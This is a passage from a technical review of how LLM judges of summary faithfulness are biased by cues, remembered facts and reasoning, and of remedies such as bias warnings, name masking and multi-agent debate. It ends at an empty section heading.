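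Having a judge review its own verdict can also make results worse when nothing has misled it. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) had six older models, including GPT-4o, review their own verdicts using prompts that did not name a bias. It reports that results got worse for nearly every combination of model and prompt, though only slightly for the stronger models. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found similarly mixed results when 29 open models revised their answers to questions. On one set of mathematics problems, revision raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 25.5 points but made 19.1% of its originally correct answers wrong.

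Yin and colleagues ran self-review only on items prepared to trigger the bias under review. A developer would probably run it on every summary, and most summaries might contain no cue for the bias. It therefore matters as much whether self-review makes verdicts on those summaries worse as whether it corrects biased ones.

### Leaving the bias unnamed

A developer may not know which bias to expect, so Yin and colleagues tried two other versions of self-review on Claude. In the generic version, Claude checked its verdict for "any systematic bias". The other version gave definitions of all seven biases but did not identify which one applied.

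| Test | Ordinary prompt | Bias named | Generic | All seven defined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | .954 | .974 | .954 | .944 |
| Authority | .788 | .844 | .808 | .844 |
| Length | .940 | .986 | .948 | .978 |
| Position | .874 | .926 | .932 | .902 |
| Sentiment | .864 | .898 | .902 | .898 |

Scores in the other two tests were close to the maximum throughout. The paper concludes that a general review is nearly as effective as a specific one, which is true for position and sentiment. But in the majority test the general review gained no correct verdicts, and in the authority test it gained 10, compared with 28 for the specific review. Listing all seven biases worked as well as naming the right one in the authority test, but not in the majority test.

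For cues that suggest an answer, it seems to help if the developer can tell the judge what to look for. The researchers did not try listing several biases in an advance warning, which would take only one call and so cost less than a review.

### When the cue always marks the wrong answer

The authority test is more seriously flawed because it always attaches the invented citations to the wrong answer. A judge could get every item right by rejecting whichever answer cites a source, even if it ignored the question.

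The warning may encourage this shortcut. It tells the judge to be suspicious of citations and not to penalise an answer for sounding casual. The researchers had rewritten the right answers to sound casual, so a judge that took both remarks as hints would choose the casual answer every time. The warning literally tells the judge to ignore citations, but the test can't distinguish a judge that does so from one that counts them against an answer.

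The missing condition is the same test with the citation attached to the correct answer. In the table below, the first column of figures shows Gemma's actual accuracy, rounded, and the other figures are made up.

| | Citation on wrong answer | Citation on right answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 51% | 89% | 70% |
| With warning, if the judge ignores citations | 75% | 75% | 75% |
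| With warning, if the judge distrusts citations | 75% | 49% | 62% |

In the second row, the warning removes the bias, while in the third it reverses the bias and makes the judge less accurate overall. Both rows have the same published result, a rise from 51% to 75%.

The authority test cannot detect overcorrection from self-review because the cited answer is wrong in every item, so more distrust of citations could only confirm a correct verdict. The paper rules out overcorrection in this test because self-review did not overturn correct verdicts, but that result does not support the conclusion.

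The majority test has the same flaw, since the 90% always favour the worse answer. Yang and colleagues found that Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically for judging, scored 1.4% on it, so it must have followed the majority nearly every time. A judge that nearly always went against the majority would score close to 100% and be just as useless. Their measure of bias wouldn't reveal this either, because it counts only changes from a correct verdict to a wrong one. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) likewise counts only verdicts that were correct to begin with.

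Of the seven tests, only the position test is balanced, because a judge loses points for favouring either the first answer or the second. On that test, the advance warning lowered Claude's score by 1.8 points and raised GPT-OSS's by 3.9 and Gemma's by 2.7. Both gains are much smaller than those in the authority test. This contrast is a reason to treat the authority gains with caution, although position may just be a harder bias to correct.

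Overcorrection could do more harm in summary labelling than in these tests, where the judge chose between two answers and marking one down only favoured the other. When a judge labels a single summary, marking it down means calling it "unfaithful". If the library article had quoted a council report and the summary correctly mentioned that report, an overcorrecting judge might label the summary unfaithful because it cites a source.

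The authority warning would also need rewriting. It tells the judge to ignore the "presence or absence of references", which makes sense when the question is whether an answer is true. But an invented reference in a summary is an unsupported claim, and the judge should fail the summary for it. A better instruction would be "Check that every report or expert mentioned in the summary also appears in the source."

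To test a warning about majority opinion, a developer could add "90% of readers found this summary accurate" to both faithful and unfaithful summaries, then repeat this with "inaccurate". Each of the four combinations needs a run with the warning and one without it, and the summaries also need runs with no majority opinion added. If the warning works, accuracy should move toward the level in those last runs for all four combinations. If the warning only makes the judge go against the stated opinion, accuracy will rise where that opinion is wrong and fall where it is right.

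### Answers that are cited and correct

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) included the missing condition in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*. They made 150 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and put the citations on the wrong answer in some comparisons and on the right answer in others. They report that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash mostly remained accurate in both cases under strict warnings about citations. This is some evidence that a warning need not make capable judges reject cited answers. However, the paper gives the detailed results only in its supplementary files, and the errors in these pairs were obvious, such as a "yes" changed to "no".

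The warnings caused a different problem in closer cases. In 100 pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion, but the cited one left out a step in the supporting evidence. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs. The table shows how often each judge chose the complete answer as the warnings became stronger.

| Judge | No warning | Don't prefer an answer for looking cited | Ignore citation formatting, length and polish | Correctness first, then relevant support |
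|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 91% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 96.5% | 82.5% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 97.5% | 89.5% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 99.5% | 97% | 43% |

Nearly all the other verdicts were ties. Some judges had stopped recognising a real difference between the answers, but they had not started to favour the weaker one. The last prompt still includes an instruction to use the completeness of the support as a tiebreaker, so Claude and Gemma were applying the warning more broadly than its wording required.

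The mildest warning was enough to remove the bias. In another set of pairs, where the cited answer was only slightly vaguer, GPT-5.5 chose it 50.5% of the time without a warning, DeepSeek 24.5% and Claude 10%. With the mildest warning, all three rates fell to zero. Stronger warnings therefore could not reduce the bias further in these pairs and could only add ties.

*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested an instruction telling chatbots not to go along with a user's mistaken belief. In several settings, the instruction reduced the share of correct answers that changed to wrong ones by up to 6.5 points. But for two of the models, the share of correct answers that changed to "uncertain" rose by up to 9.4 points. A summary judge that may answer "unclear" could react in the same way, and a developer who counts only wrong labels would miss the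 correct verdicts that changed to "unclear".

### Agreement with people is a different measure

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, compared nine strategies, including an ordinary baseline prompt, across five judges. None names a bias, and only two change just the wording of a single prompt. One gives the judge a five-criterion rubric, and the other makes it reason step by step before the verdict. The rest use several calls or a reference answer. The most successful, Combined Budget, merges the rubric with step-by-step reasoning and runs the prompt twice with the answers in opposite orders.

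The main test measured how often the judges agreed with people about 400 pairs of chat responses. These are the results for the baseline and the strategies that matter most here:

| Judge | Baseline | Rubric | Step by step | Combined Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
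| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Even if no strategy worked, about one of the 20 comparisons would look significant at the 5% level, so the study corrects for the number of tests. Soumik's abstract lists three gains that survive the correction: Combined Budget for Claude and for Gemini Flash, and step-by-step reasoning for Claude. The discussion includes only the first two. The difference seems to come from using two statistical tests. Claude's gain from step-by-step reasoning has a p-value of 0.0009 in one, which survives the correction, and 0.004 in the other, which narrowly fails. This gain is the only one from wording alone that might survive.

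Step-by-step reasoning also helped Claude on a second set of 200 pairs, where the worse answer has superficially attractive features. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 87%, and this gain too remained significant after correction. The other judges gained four points or less. The rubric lowered Llama's accuracy on these pairs by eight points, but this drop was not significant after correction.

These experiments don't contain an inserted cue such as a majority opinion or an earlier verdict. After a prompt change, a judge could agree with people more often and still follow a reviewer's note. It could also start ignoring such notes but agree with people no more than before, if its remaining errors have other causes.

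Soumik's separate bias tests show that a judge's agreement with people and its bias can change independently. In one test, the judge compared the same content with and without formatting such as headings and bullet points. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one. Combined Budget raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 points, but Claude's formatting bias also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. For Gemini Pro, step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias from 0.76 to 0.60 and left agreement almost unchanged.

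Another test paired short answers with longer versions that added only filler. GPT-4o showed almost no preference with the baseline prompt (−0.04), but it favoured the padded answers when it used step-by-step reasoning (+0.26). Its agreement with people rose by 0.4 points in the main test, so that measure alone would not have revealed the new bias.

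## Facts the judge believes but the source does not state

A judge may still rely on facts from its training after every citation and reviewer's note has been deleted. If the library summary begins "Marlow Road library, which dates from 1936, has reopened", a judge whose training data included the date may pass the sentence, even though the article never gives it.

A model that has learned a statement as true is more likely to label it as following from a given text, regardless of what the text contains. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) called this attestation bias.

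*Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* measured this problem using news articles and their summaries. The researchers added a short description to a name in each summary. For example, they added "home nation of the United Kingdom" after "Scotland" in a summary of an article about a Scottish health study. The phrase is true, but the article doesn't state it. The judge had to decide whether each summary was faithful to the article and, separately, factually correct.

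GPT-4o judged both faithfulness and factual accuracy correctly for 95% of the 410 summaries with false descriptions, but for only 41% of the 501 with true ones. Some of these errors would not affect a faithfulness label. In the Scottish example, GPT-4o correctly called the summary unfaithful but wrongly called it factually incorrect. When the researchers asked it to think step by step, its accuracy on summaries with true descriptions fell from 41% to 22%. They read 30 of the errors it made in that condition, and in 19 it had accepted the summary as faithful. If those 30 are typical, GPT-4o accepted about half of the summaries with true but unsupported descriptions as faithful when it reasoned step by step.

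### Short texts about famous names

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested newer models on a simpler task. They wrote short texts that used the names of 995 people with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages but described ordinary lives. The models labelled each person's occupation, country of residence, age bracket and gender. The prompt told them to "Use only information that the text states or clearly implies" and to answer "cannot_determine" if the text did not give enough information.

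Each name appeared in four kinds of text:

- a text whose facts matched the famous person's;
- a text that openly contradicted them, for instance by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg;
- a text that contradicted them through clues, such as a birth year and a remark about fixing pipes;
- a silent text, which might say only that the person had joined a choir and was patient and good-humoured.

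The researchers also ran each text with up to four control names. One shared the famous person's first name, one shared the surname, one differed from the full name by a single edit, and one was an unrelated name matched for region and gender. Any difference in results between the famous name and the unrelated one should therefore come from the model's prior information about the famous person.

The models were Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. In a separate test they recognised 93 to 99% of the famous names. When the text contradicted the facts about a famous person, none of the models answered from memory under the ordinary prompt. When the text did not give the person's occupation, age or country, Claude and Gemini always answered "cannot_determine". GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's occupation 17.0% of the time, age bracket 14.9% and country 6.8%, and never did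 so for the unrelated names. After reading that "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden", it chose "entertainment" and explained that she "is identified as an entertainer".

Sharing only a first name or surname with a celebrity had no effect, and one-edit names had an effect of about 1%. The labels therefore came from knowledge of a particular person rather than associations with part of the name. The effect was larger for people with sustained public attention (30.7 points for occupation) than for those who attracted interest for a single month (7.3 points).

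Wang and Song conclude that models follow the text when it conflicts with memory and rely on memory when the text doesn't state the fact. The texts that omit the fact support the second claim for one of the three models. The first claim needs more caution, because a text about a plumber in Winnipeg doesn't contradict what a model has learned about an actor of the same name. The model can treat them as different people. A model judging summaries can rarely resolve a conflict this way, since an article about Scotland is about the same Scotland it learned about in training.

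### Labels that are true but unsupported

GPT-5.6 Luna gave 359 specific occupation, age and country labels for famous names in texts that supported none of those labels. According to the database Wikidata, 354 of them (98.6%) were true of the famous person. A developer who checked the labels against Wikidata would therefore have found them nearly perfect. Human checkers could also accept the unsupported labels if they recognised the names and didn't go back to the text.

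A summary pipeline can hide the error in the same way. If a developer checks the judge's verdict by looking up the library's opening date, the search will confirm 1936 and the verdict will look right. The test set has to include summaries that add true facts the source does not support, and developers have to label each claim by comparing it with the source.

Even the models that abstained on occupation, age and country used some outside knowledge. All three often inferred gender from a first name in texts that did not state it. Gemini also rated job applicants for leadership from notes that mentioned only hobbies, and a famous name raised its average score from 1.08 to about 1.36 out of 10. Its occupation and age labels for the same notes did not move toward the famous person's. A check of labels alone could miss a shift that appears in scores, as it could when earlier scores are left in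 the prompt.

### Incentives, reminders and masked names

Wang and Song then added one sentence at a time to the prompt, or replaced the name with a placeholder. For texts that did not state the relevant fact, the table shows how many percentage points more often GPT-5.6 Luna gave the remembered label for a famous name than for an unrelated one.

| Change to the prompt | Occupation | Age | Country |
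|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| Work as fast as possible | 20.0 | 16.8 | 11.0 |
| Experts will check the labels, and inaccurate annotators will be removed | 25.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 |
| Bonus for every label other than "cannot_determine" | 29.3 | 27.4 | 14.6 |
| Reminder that the person may share a celebrity's name | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Name replaced with a placeholder | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus rewards guessing, so its effect is unsurprising. The threat is more worrying because a careful developer might write something like it. It calls for accuracy without defining it, and a remembered occupation is accurate in the ordinary sense even if the article does not state it. Wang and Song recommend defining accuracy as agreement with the text. They did not test that wording, but "Accuracy here means agreement with the article" would be easy to add to a summary judge's prompt. Claude and Gemini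 barely reacted to any of the incentives.

The reminder combined a statement that the person in the text was not the celebrity with an instruction to "label only what the text says about this person". It removed the effect completely, probably because it gave the model a reason to treat its knowledge as irrelevant. That reason would be false for most summaries. The reminder also reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7% in texts that stated the person's gender.

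Masking the name worked equally well and raised accuracy on gender to 100%, because the model then had to rely on the pronouns. For a summary, a developer could replace each name with the same placeholder in both the article and the summary. The judge would then find it hard to confirm from memory that "[LIBRARY]" dates from 1936. However, the rest of the article may give away the name, and if the summary names the wrong councillor, that name needs its own placeholder or the masking will hide the error.

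Another option is to run the judge with and without masking and check where its answers differ. Using the masked answer in those cases raised GPT-5.6 Luna's overall accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9%, but required a second call for every item.

### Telling the judge to use only the source

All of these prompts included the instruction to use only the text and the option to abstain. Wang and Song ran no version without them, so their results can't show how much either one helped. Without them, Claude and Gemini might still have abstained, or they might have used their memories as often as GPT-5.6 Luna did. The instruction was not enough to stop GPT-5.6 Luna from using its memory. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) also told its three fact-checking models to use only the supplied evidence and offered "Not Enough Evidence" as an answer, but it gave all three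 the same prompt, so its results can't show how much either one helped.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with and without such an instruction. The judges graded answers to factual questions against a reference answer. The researchers replaced the correct reference with a wrong one and wrote a matching answer, which the judge should have marked correct. In one case the reference gave Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. When asked to reason before grading, GPT-4o rejected the matching answer because the enemy "should be Shere Khan".

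The instruction was to grade "based ONLY on the given gold target", with a warning that the reference might differ from GPT-4o's own knowledge. The table shows how many points of accuracy GPT-4o lost when the reference was wrong, averaged over four sets of questions.

| Prompt | Unrelated wrong reference | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36 | 14 |
| Use only the reference | 24 | 12 |
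| Examples with wrong references | 34 | 16 |
| Step by step | 39 | 8 |

The instruction removed about a third of the loss when the reference was unrelated to the question, but only about a tenth when it was plausible. Step-by-step reasoning helped with plausible references and slightly hurt with unrelated ones. GPT-4o may have treated an absurd reference as a mistake in the data to correct. An article gives a judge more reason to accept a surprising claim than a reference answer alone does.

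Lee and colleagues stress that larger models were not reliably better, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any of these tests. A judge of that generation may follow a source almost perfectly even when the source contradicts what it believes. However, Lee and colleagues did not test references that leave out the fact being judged, and GPT-5.6 Luna went wrong on those.

For summaries, the instruction should therefore specify how to treat facts the source does not state. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) used a judge prompt that counts facts as hallucinated if they are "only true based on external knowledge not present in the context". This rules out the 1936 date more clearly than "use only the source" does. The prompt is an example of good wording, but it is not evidence that the wording works.

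Some prompts instead use three verdicts. The prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) offers "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient", and tells the judge to mark any claim the evidence doesn't mention as "insufficient", never "refuted". The researchers added this rule because a judge without it marks unmentioned claims as refuted. A summary judge could use the same three verdicts for each claim, with the developer counting both "refuted" and "insufficient" as unfaithful. A judge that tends not to reject claims it recognises as true might be more likely to mark them "insufficient", though this is a guess. The "insufficient" verdict is separate from the "unclear" option described earlier.

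A strict ban on outside knowledge can also make a judge reject claims that the source supports. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) give the example of a golf article that says Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and a summary that says he won the Masters six times. Only a reader who knows that the winner gets a green jacket can see that the article supports the summary. They label such sentences "Out-Dependent", meaning that the document implies them only in combination with outside knowledge. About 9% of the sentences in their model-written summaries were Out-Dependent.

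By that definition, the 1936 date is also Out-Dependent, because outside knowledge confirms it. But knowing the library's date adds a fact that the article doesn't state, whereas knowing about green jackets helps the judge understand what the article says. A developer could put this distinction in the prompt by writing, "You may use general knowledge to understand the source, but not to add facts to it", and giving an example of each.

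### Reasoning that starts from a belief

Asking for reasoning before the verdict is supposed to make the judge look at the evidence first. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) studied whether a model's initial belief affects the reasoning it then writes. The models in the study answered multiple-choice questions and did not judge summaries.

To estimate the belief, they measured the probability that a model gave each option before writing any reasoning. They averaged the log probabilities of the words (strictly, tokens) in each option and rescaled the results so that the options' probabilities, *p*ᵢ, added up to 1. They then measured uncertainty as

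*H* = −(1 / log *n*) Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *n* is the number of options. A value of 0 means that the model is certain, and 1 means that it finds all the options equally likely. With two options, probabilities of 95% and 5% give an *H* of about 0.29.

The researchers treated reasoning as two stages, first writing it and then using it to choose an answer. With *Q* for the question, *B* for the belief, *R* for the written reasoning and *A* for the answer,

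P(*A*, *R* | *Q*, *B*) = P(*R* | *Q*, *B*) × P(*A* | *Q*, *R*, *B*).

The belief appears in both terms on the right, so it can influence what the model writes and how much attention the model pays to what it has written.

The main analysis used Mistral 7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. When the model began with a strong belief, it wrote shorter reasoning that was more likely to support the answer it already preferred. It also explained that answer more and gave fewer reasons against the others. When the belief was strong, the quality of the reasoning made less difference to the final answer.

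These correlations could arise without confirmation bias, since a model that is confident because a question is easy should also write a short argument and keep its answer. The researchers therefore gave one model reasoning written by another, using questions where that reasoning supported a different answer from the one the receiving model had initially preferred. On CommonsenseQA, Mistral followed OLMo2 7B's reasoning 83% of the time when its own belief was weak and 51% when it was strong. With the roles reversed, the figures were 78% and 50%. Questions about social situations showed the same pattern.

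This is better evidence that beliefs affect how a model uses reasoning, but it does not show that the effect is harmful. The researchers counted how often the model followed the reasoning, whether or not it was right. A confident model may have had good grounds to reject it.

Reasoning helped most with algebra, where it raised accuracy by 13 to 28 points for the three models tested. On CommonsenseQA, it lowered Mistral's accuracy by 2 points but raised Llama 3 8B's by 4 and OLMo2's by 14. Wan and colleagues argue that confirmation bias can have a greater effect when a task depends on unstated knowledge. They tested this by adding the facts needed to answer the yes/no questions in StrategyQA. The benefit of reasoning roughly doubled for Mistral (from 3.5 to 7.4 points) and Llama (from 2.6 to 5.7), but shrank slightly for OLMo2. With only 229 questions, chance could explain these changes.

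A summary judge has the relevant facts in its prompt, so it may gain more from reasoning than a model answering from memory. But the fall from 41% to 22% in GPT-4o's results came from real source-summary pairs, and step-by-step reasoning also increased anchoring on a prior score. A judge can use its reasoning to check the source or to justify accepting a claim it already believes.

Wan and colleagues did not study newer models trained to reason, which may behave differently. In the grading tests by Lee and colleagues, one version of Qwen3 30B lost 29 points on general-knowledge questions with unrelated references, while the version trained to reason lost 7.

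Asking the judge to quote the source first should be safer here than asking it to explain its reasoning, because it can't supply the quotation from memory and a simple program can check that the quotation appears in the article. The judge might still quote the sentence about the reopening and treat it as support, so the prompt should also require that the quoted sentence be enough to convince a reader who knows nothing else about the library.

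### Confirmation bias or a misreading of the task?

When a source contains nothing about a claim, the judge has no evidence to read selectively. A judge that passes the 1936 date may be answering "Is this true?" instead of "Does the article say this?" It would then be misreading the task, and defining the task more clearly should fix that.

GPT-4o's step-by-step answer about Scotland looks like such a misreading. The model called the added phrase "factual but irrelevant to the core details" and concluded that nothing in the summary deviated from or misrepresented the article. The ambiguous prompt described earlier introduces the task in almost those words, and a true addition arguably neither deviates from an article nor misrepresents it. But three labelled examples raised GPT-4o's score on the true additions only from 41% to 47%, so either the examples didn't make the task clear or misunderstanding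 was not the whole problem.

GPT-5.6 Luna abstained on the unrelated names in Wang and Song's experiment, but this doesn't show whether it treated its memory as a permitted source. Even if it did, it would have had to abstain, because it had no information about those people.

The wrong reference answers are more informative, because rejecting evidence that conflicts with a belief is closer to confirmation bias than adding a fact the source does not state. When the wrong answer matched what judges already believed, they lost almost no accuracy, so they could follow the grading procedure. When it didn't match, GPT-4o still lost 24 points with unrelated references, even after the prompt told it that the reference might differ from its own knowledge.

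A developer could test why a summary judge accepts a date that the article doesn't state. If the summary says a library opened in 1936, the developer could change the article to say only that it "opened between the wars", which is consistent with 1936 but doesn't establish it. The prompt would state that a true claim still fails if the article doesn't support it. If the judge passes the date for a library it knows but rejects the same wording for an invented one, its knowledge has probably changed how it reads the evidence, which would be confirmation bias. If it passes known dates only when the prompt leaves out that instruction, it was probably misreading the task.

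The test depends on knowing what the judge believes. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) records a fact-checking model's knowledge of a claim before showing it any evidence. A developer can do the same by asking the judge about the library's date in a separate call.

An easier check is to delete the sentence that supports a claim and run the judge again, much as *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) does with evidence for factual claims. If the judge still labels the claim supported and nothing else in the article implies it, the verdict did not depend on the source. This wouldn't distinguish misreading from bias, but it would find the affected claims without anyone guessing which facts the judge has memorized.

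## Judges assigned opposite starting positions

*Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) introduces MADISSE, a method that deliberately gives language-model judges opposing expectations, whereas the remedies so far try to stop an expectation from affecting the verdict. Some instances of a model start from the position that a summary is faithful and others from the position that it is unfaithful, and then they argue.

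Assigning opposite positions is meant to catch errors that single judges miss. According to the paper, fluent text often fools single judges. In the original library summary, for example, "repairs that cost the council £2.4 million" reads well, and the article mentions both the council and the figure. A judge that expects a decent summary may not check further. Having it review its own verdict may not help much, since the review starts from that verdict. An instance that has to argue for "unfaithful" must look for a mismatch, and it has a good chance of finding the article's statement that "The council paid half".

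### From an assigned verdict to a final one

A debate about the ambiguous claim that the children's room opens in March could go like this (the arguments are made up):

1. **Assignment.** One instance receives the verdict "faithful" and another "unfaithful", whatever either would have concluded alone.
2. **Justification.** Each has to give a reason for its verdict. The first argues that the article's "shut until March" means the closure ends in March. The second argues that the article says how long the room will stay shut and never promises an opening.
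3. **Debate.** Over several rounds, each reads the other's case and replies. The first points out that an ordinary reader would expect the room to open in March. The second can give way or hold out for the stricter reading.
4. **Decision.** If they agree, that is the verdict. If they don't, a vote or another judge has to settle it.

A single judge told to consider the opposite, as participants in the psychology experiments were, writes both cases itself and can easily make one weak, whereas in a debate each case has its own advocate.

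The equal split also guarantees a disagreement. Without assigned positions, instances of the same model will often reach the same verdict, which leaves them nothing to debate. Koupaee and colleagues report that the split made positions more varied and debates more meaningful, and helped the judges find more errors. But a judge that flagged every summary would also find more errors, so the gain has to be weighed against false alarms.

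### When both verdicts can be defended

Koupaee and colleagues also noticed that some summaries in recent faithfulness datasets are neither clearly faithful nor clearly unfaithful. They added ambiguity as a dimension, with a taxonomy of the forms it takes. The claim about March would be a good candidate for the ambiguous label, since both sides of the debate above have a reasonable case, but a dataset with only two labels would still count one side as wrong.

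They report that debate can help identify ambiguous summaries and that the method performs even better on unambiguous ones. One would expect the second result from almost any judge. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries are ambiguous, and a judge matches the recorded label on half of those and on 80% of the rest. Its accuracy is 77% on the full set and 80% without the ambiguous cases, although its verdicts are the same. To credit debate with the improvement, a developer would have to show that a single judge gains less when the same cases are removed.

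A developer could also use debate to detect ambiguous summaries. Instances assigned opposite positions will produce two arguments about any summary, even one that plainly contradicts its source, so the existence of both arguments isn't evidence of ambiguity. Continued disagreement after several rounds is better evidence, although it could also occur because the instances rarely change their positions. The developer could then send the summary to a person, as with an "unclear" verdict.

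### What opposition can cancel

An assigned position is an expectation cue, and MADISSE relies on the model's tendency to follow it. A toy model helps to show which biases this can balance. Let *x* be how strongly an instance would favour "faithful" with no expectation at all, with negative values favouring "unfaithful". Let *a* be the pull of being assigned "faithful", *b* the pull of being assigned "unfaithful", and *c* the pull of anything that every instance sees, such as a reviewer's note. Then

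instance assigned "faithful" = *x* + *a* + *c*,

instance assigned "unfaithful" = *x* − *b* + *c*,

average = *x* + *c* + (*a* − *b*)/2.

If the two pulls are equal, they cancel in the average, leaving *x* + *c*, which still includes the full effect of the reviewer's note. With *x* = 1, *a* = *b* = 3 and *c* = −2, the instances score 2 and −4 and the average is −1, so the note has changed the verdict from "faithful" to "unfaithful" even though the assignments were balanced. A real debate doesn't simply average the scores, and an instance arguing for "faithful" might persuade the others that the note is wrong. But the design doesn't guarantee this, and Koupaee and colleagues did not test MADISSE with an inserted expectation cue.

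The two starting positions may not influence the judgement equally either. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already believe, so the judge's own knowledge could again affect the result. If the model knows that the library dates from 1936, the instance defending that sentence may make the better case.

Having to defend a position can also make a model reason worse. In *Multi-Agent LLM Debate Unveils the Premise Left Unsaid* (Ku, Shin and colleagues, 2025), models debated what an argument leaves unstated. They performed worse when they had to defend assigned positions, because they rigidly supported flawed reasoning. This task differs from checking a summary, so the result may not carry over.

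### A panel that checks claims against evidence

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) is the closest recent test of debate on this kind of task. Three instances of GPT-5.5 Chat decided whether the supplied evidence supported a claim. A skeptic looked for contradictions and gaps, an advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and a domain expert checked whether the evidence was complete. They judged independently, read one another's arguments and judged again, and the majority decided most cases. The skeptic and advocate lean toward opposite verdicts, but unlike in MADISSE, no instance starts with a fixed verdict.

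The table compares the panel with a single judge on six datasets, each with equal numbers of supported and unsupported items. The last two columns show how the panel's results on each kind of item differed from the single judge's, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Single judge, accuracy | Panel, accuracy | Supported items passed | Unsupported items caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 76.8% | 85.3% | +18.0 | −1.1 |
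| Composed | 48.5% | 50.5% | +3.6 | +0.3 |
| RAGTruth | 63.8% | 65.8% | −6.7 | +10.7 |
| HaluEval | 82.4% | 82.9% | +2.4 | −1.3 |
| WiCE | 82.8% | 80.9% | −8.0 | +4.1 |
| SciFact | 81.3% | 76.9% | −7.1 | −1.7 |

Only the gains on VitaminC and Composed and the loss on SciFact are clearly larger than chance would explain. The single judge was also a different model, GPT-5 mini, so the table can't separate the effect of debate from the effect of the model. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single judge instead, it scored 90.9% on VitaminC and the panel's advantage there disappeared.

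Ji concludes that the panel mostly moved the threshold for calling a claim supported, which helps when the single judge had been too strict or too lenient and hurts otherwise. The second-round arguments mostly repeated material from the first, which supports this reading. However, hiding the earlier arguments from the panel lowered its accuracy on WiCE from 83.6% to 78.8%. This comparison, which keeps the model the same, is the best sign in the study that the exchange did some good.

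Composed most resembles a summary, because each item joins four claims and counts as supported only if all four are. The panel scored 50.5% on it, no better than guessing. It passed just 3.8% of the fully supported items, and the single judge passed 0.2%. Small errors accumulating across the four claims can't explain this. On WiCE, which supplied the claims, the single judge passed 87.5% of supported items, so four independent checks should have passed about 59%. Something about the joined claims, or the evidence supplied with them, led both systems to reject nearly all the supported items, and debate barely helped.

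Giving the instances different roles barely helped because they made the same mistakes. On a scale where 1 means that two instances are always wrong on the same items, the skeptic and the advocate scored 0.98 on Composed, though one was told to find fault and the other to defend. On WiCE they scored only 0.29, but the advocate and the domain expert scored 0.93, and together they could outvote the skeptic. Assigning opposite verdicts would force the instances to disagree at the start, but it would not make them prone to different mistakes.

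### Errors that are not there

An instance assigned "unfaithful" has to find something wrong even when nothing is. If the claim is that the library has reopened, the instance could argue that it has only partly reopened because the children's room is closed. That argument sounds careful, and a judge that tends to flag possible errors might accept it.

Ji's results on RAGTruth show why this matters. The panel caught more unsupported items than the single judge but passed fewer supported ones, and came out 2 points ahead because the dataset contains equal numbers of each. If the same changes occurred in 1,000 summaries of which 100 were unfaithful, the panel would catch about 11 more of the unfaithful ones and fail to pass about 60 more of the faithful ones. Its accuracy would be 5 points lower than the single judge's. (Some of the 60 could be abstentions, which Ji counts as errors.)

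Rewriting the roles did not remove the problem. Ji had a model revise the three prompts in seven ways and tested the results on 120 new items, half of them supported. The panel misjudged the same 49 items with every version, including the original. Forty of these were supported claims that the panel had called unsupported, which is two-thirds of the supported items.

The best revision told the skeptic not to reject valid paraphrases or direct inferences, and to answer "not grounded" instead of abstaining when support was missing. Accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.2%, and by a similar amount on a second set of 120 items. The first gain is not significant after correction for the seven versions tested. Still, both instructions fit the definition of faithfulness, and a developer could give them to the instance that argues for "unfaithful". That instance could then object to the 1936 date but not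 to a fair paraphrase.

The order of speaking can also affect the verdict. In Ji's panel, the verdict tended to favor the first speaker's position, and accuracy on SciFact ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% depending on the order. A developer using opposite assignments should therefore run each debate in both orders, which doubles the several model calls already needed per summary.

### A decider that already has an answer

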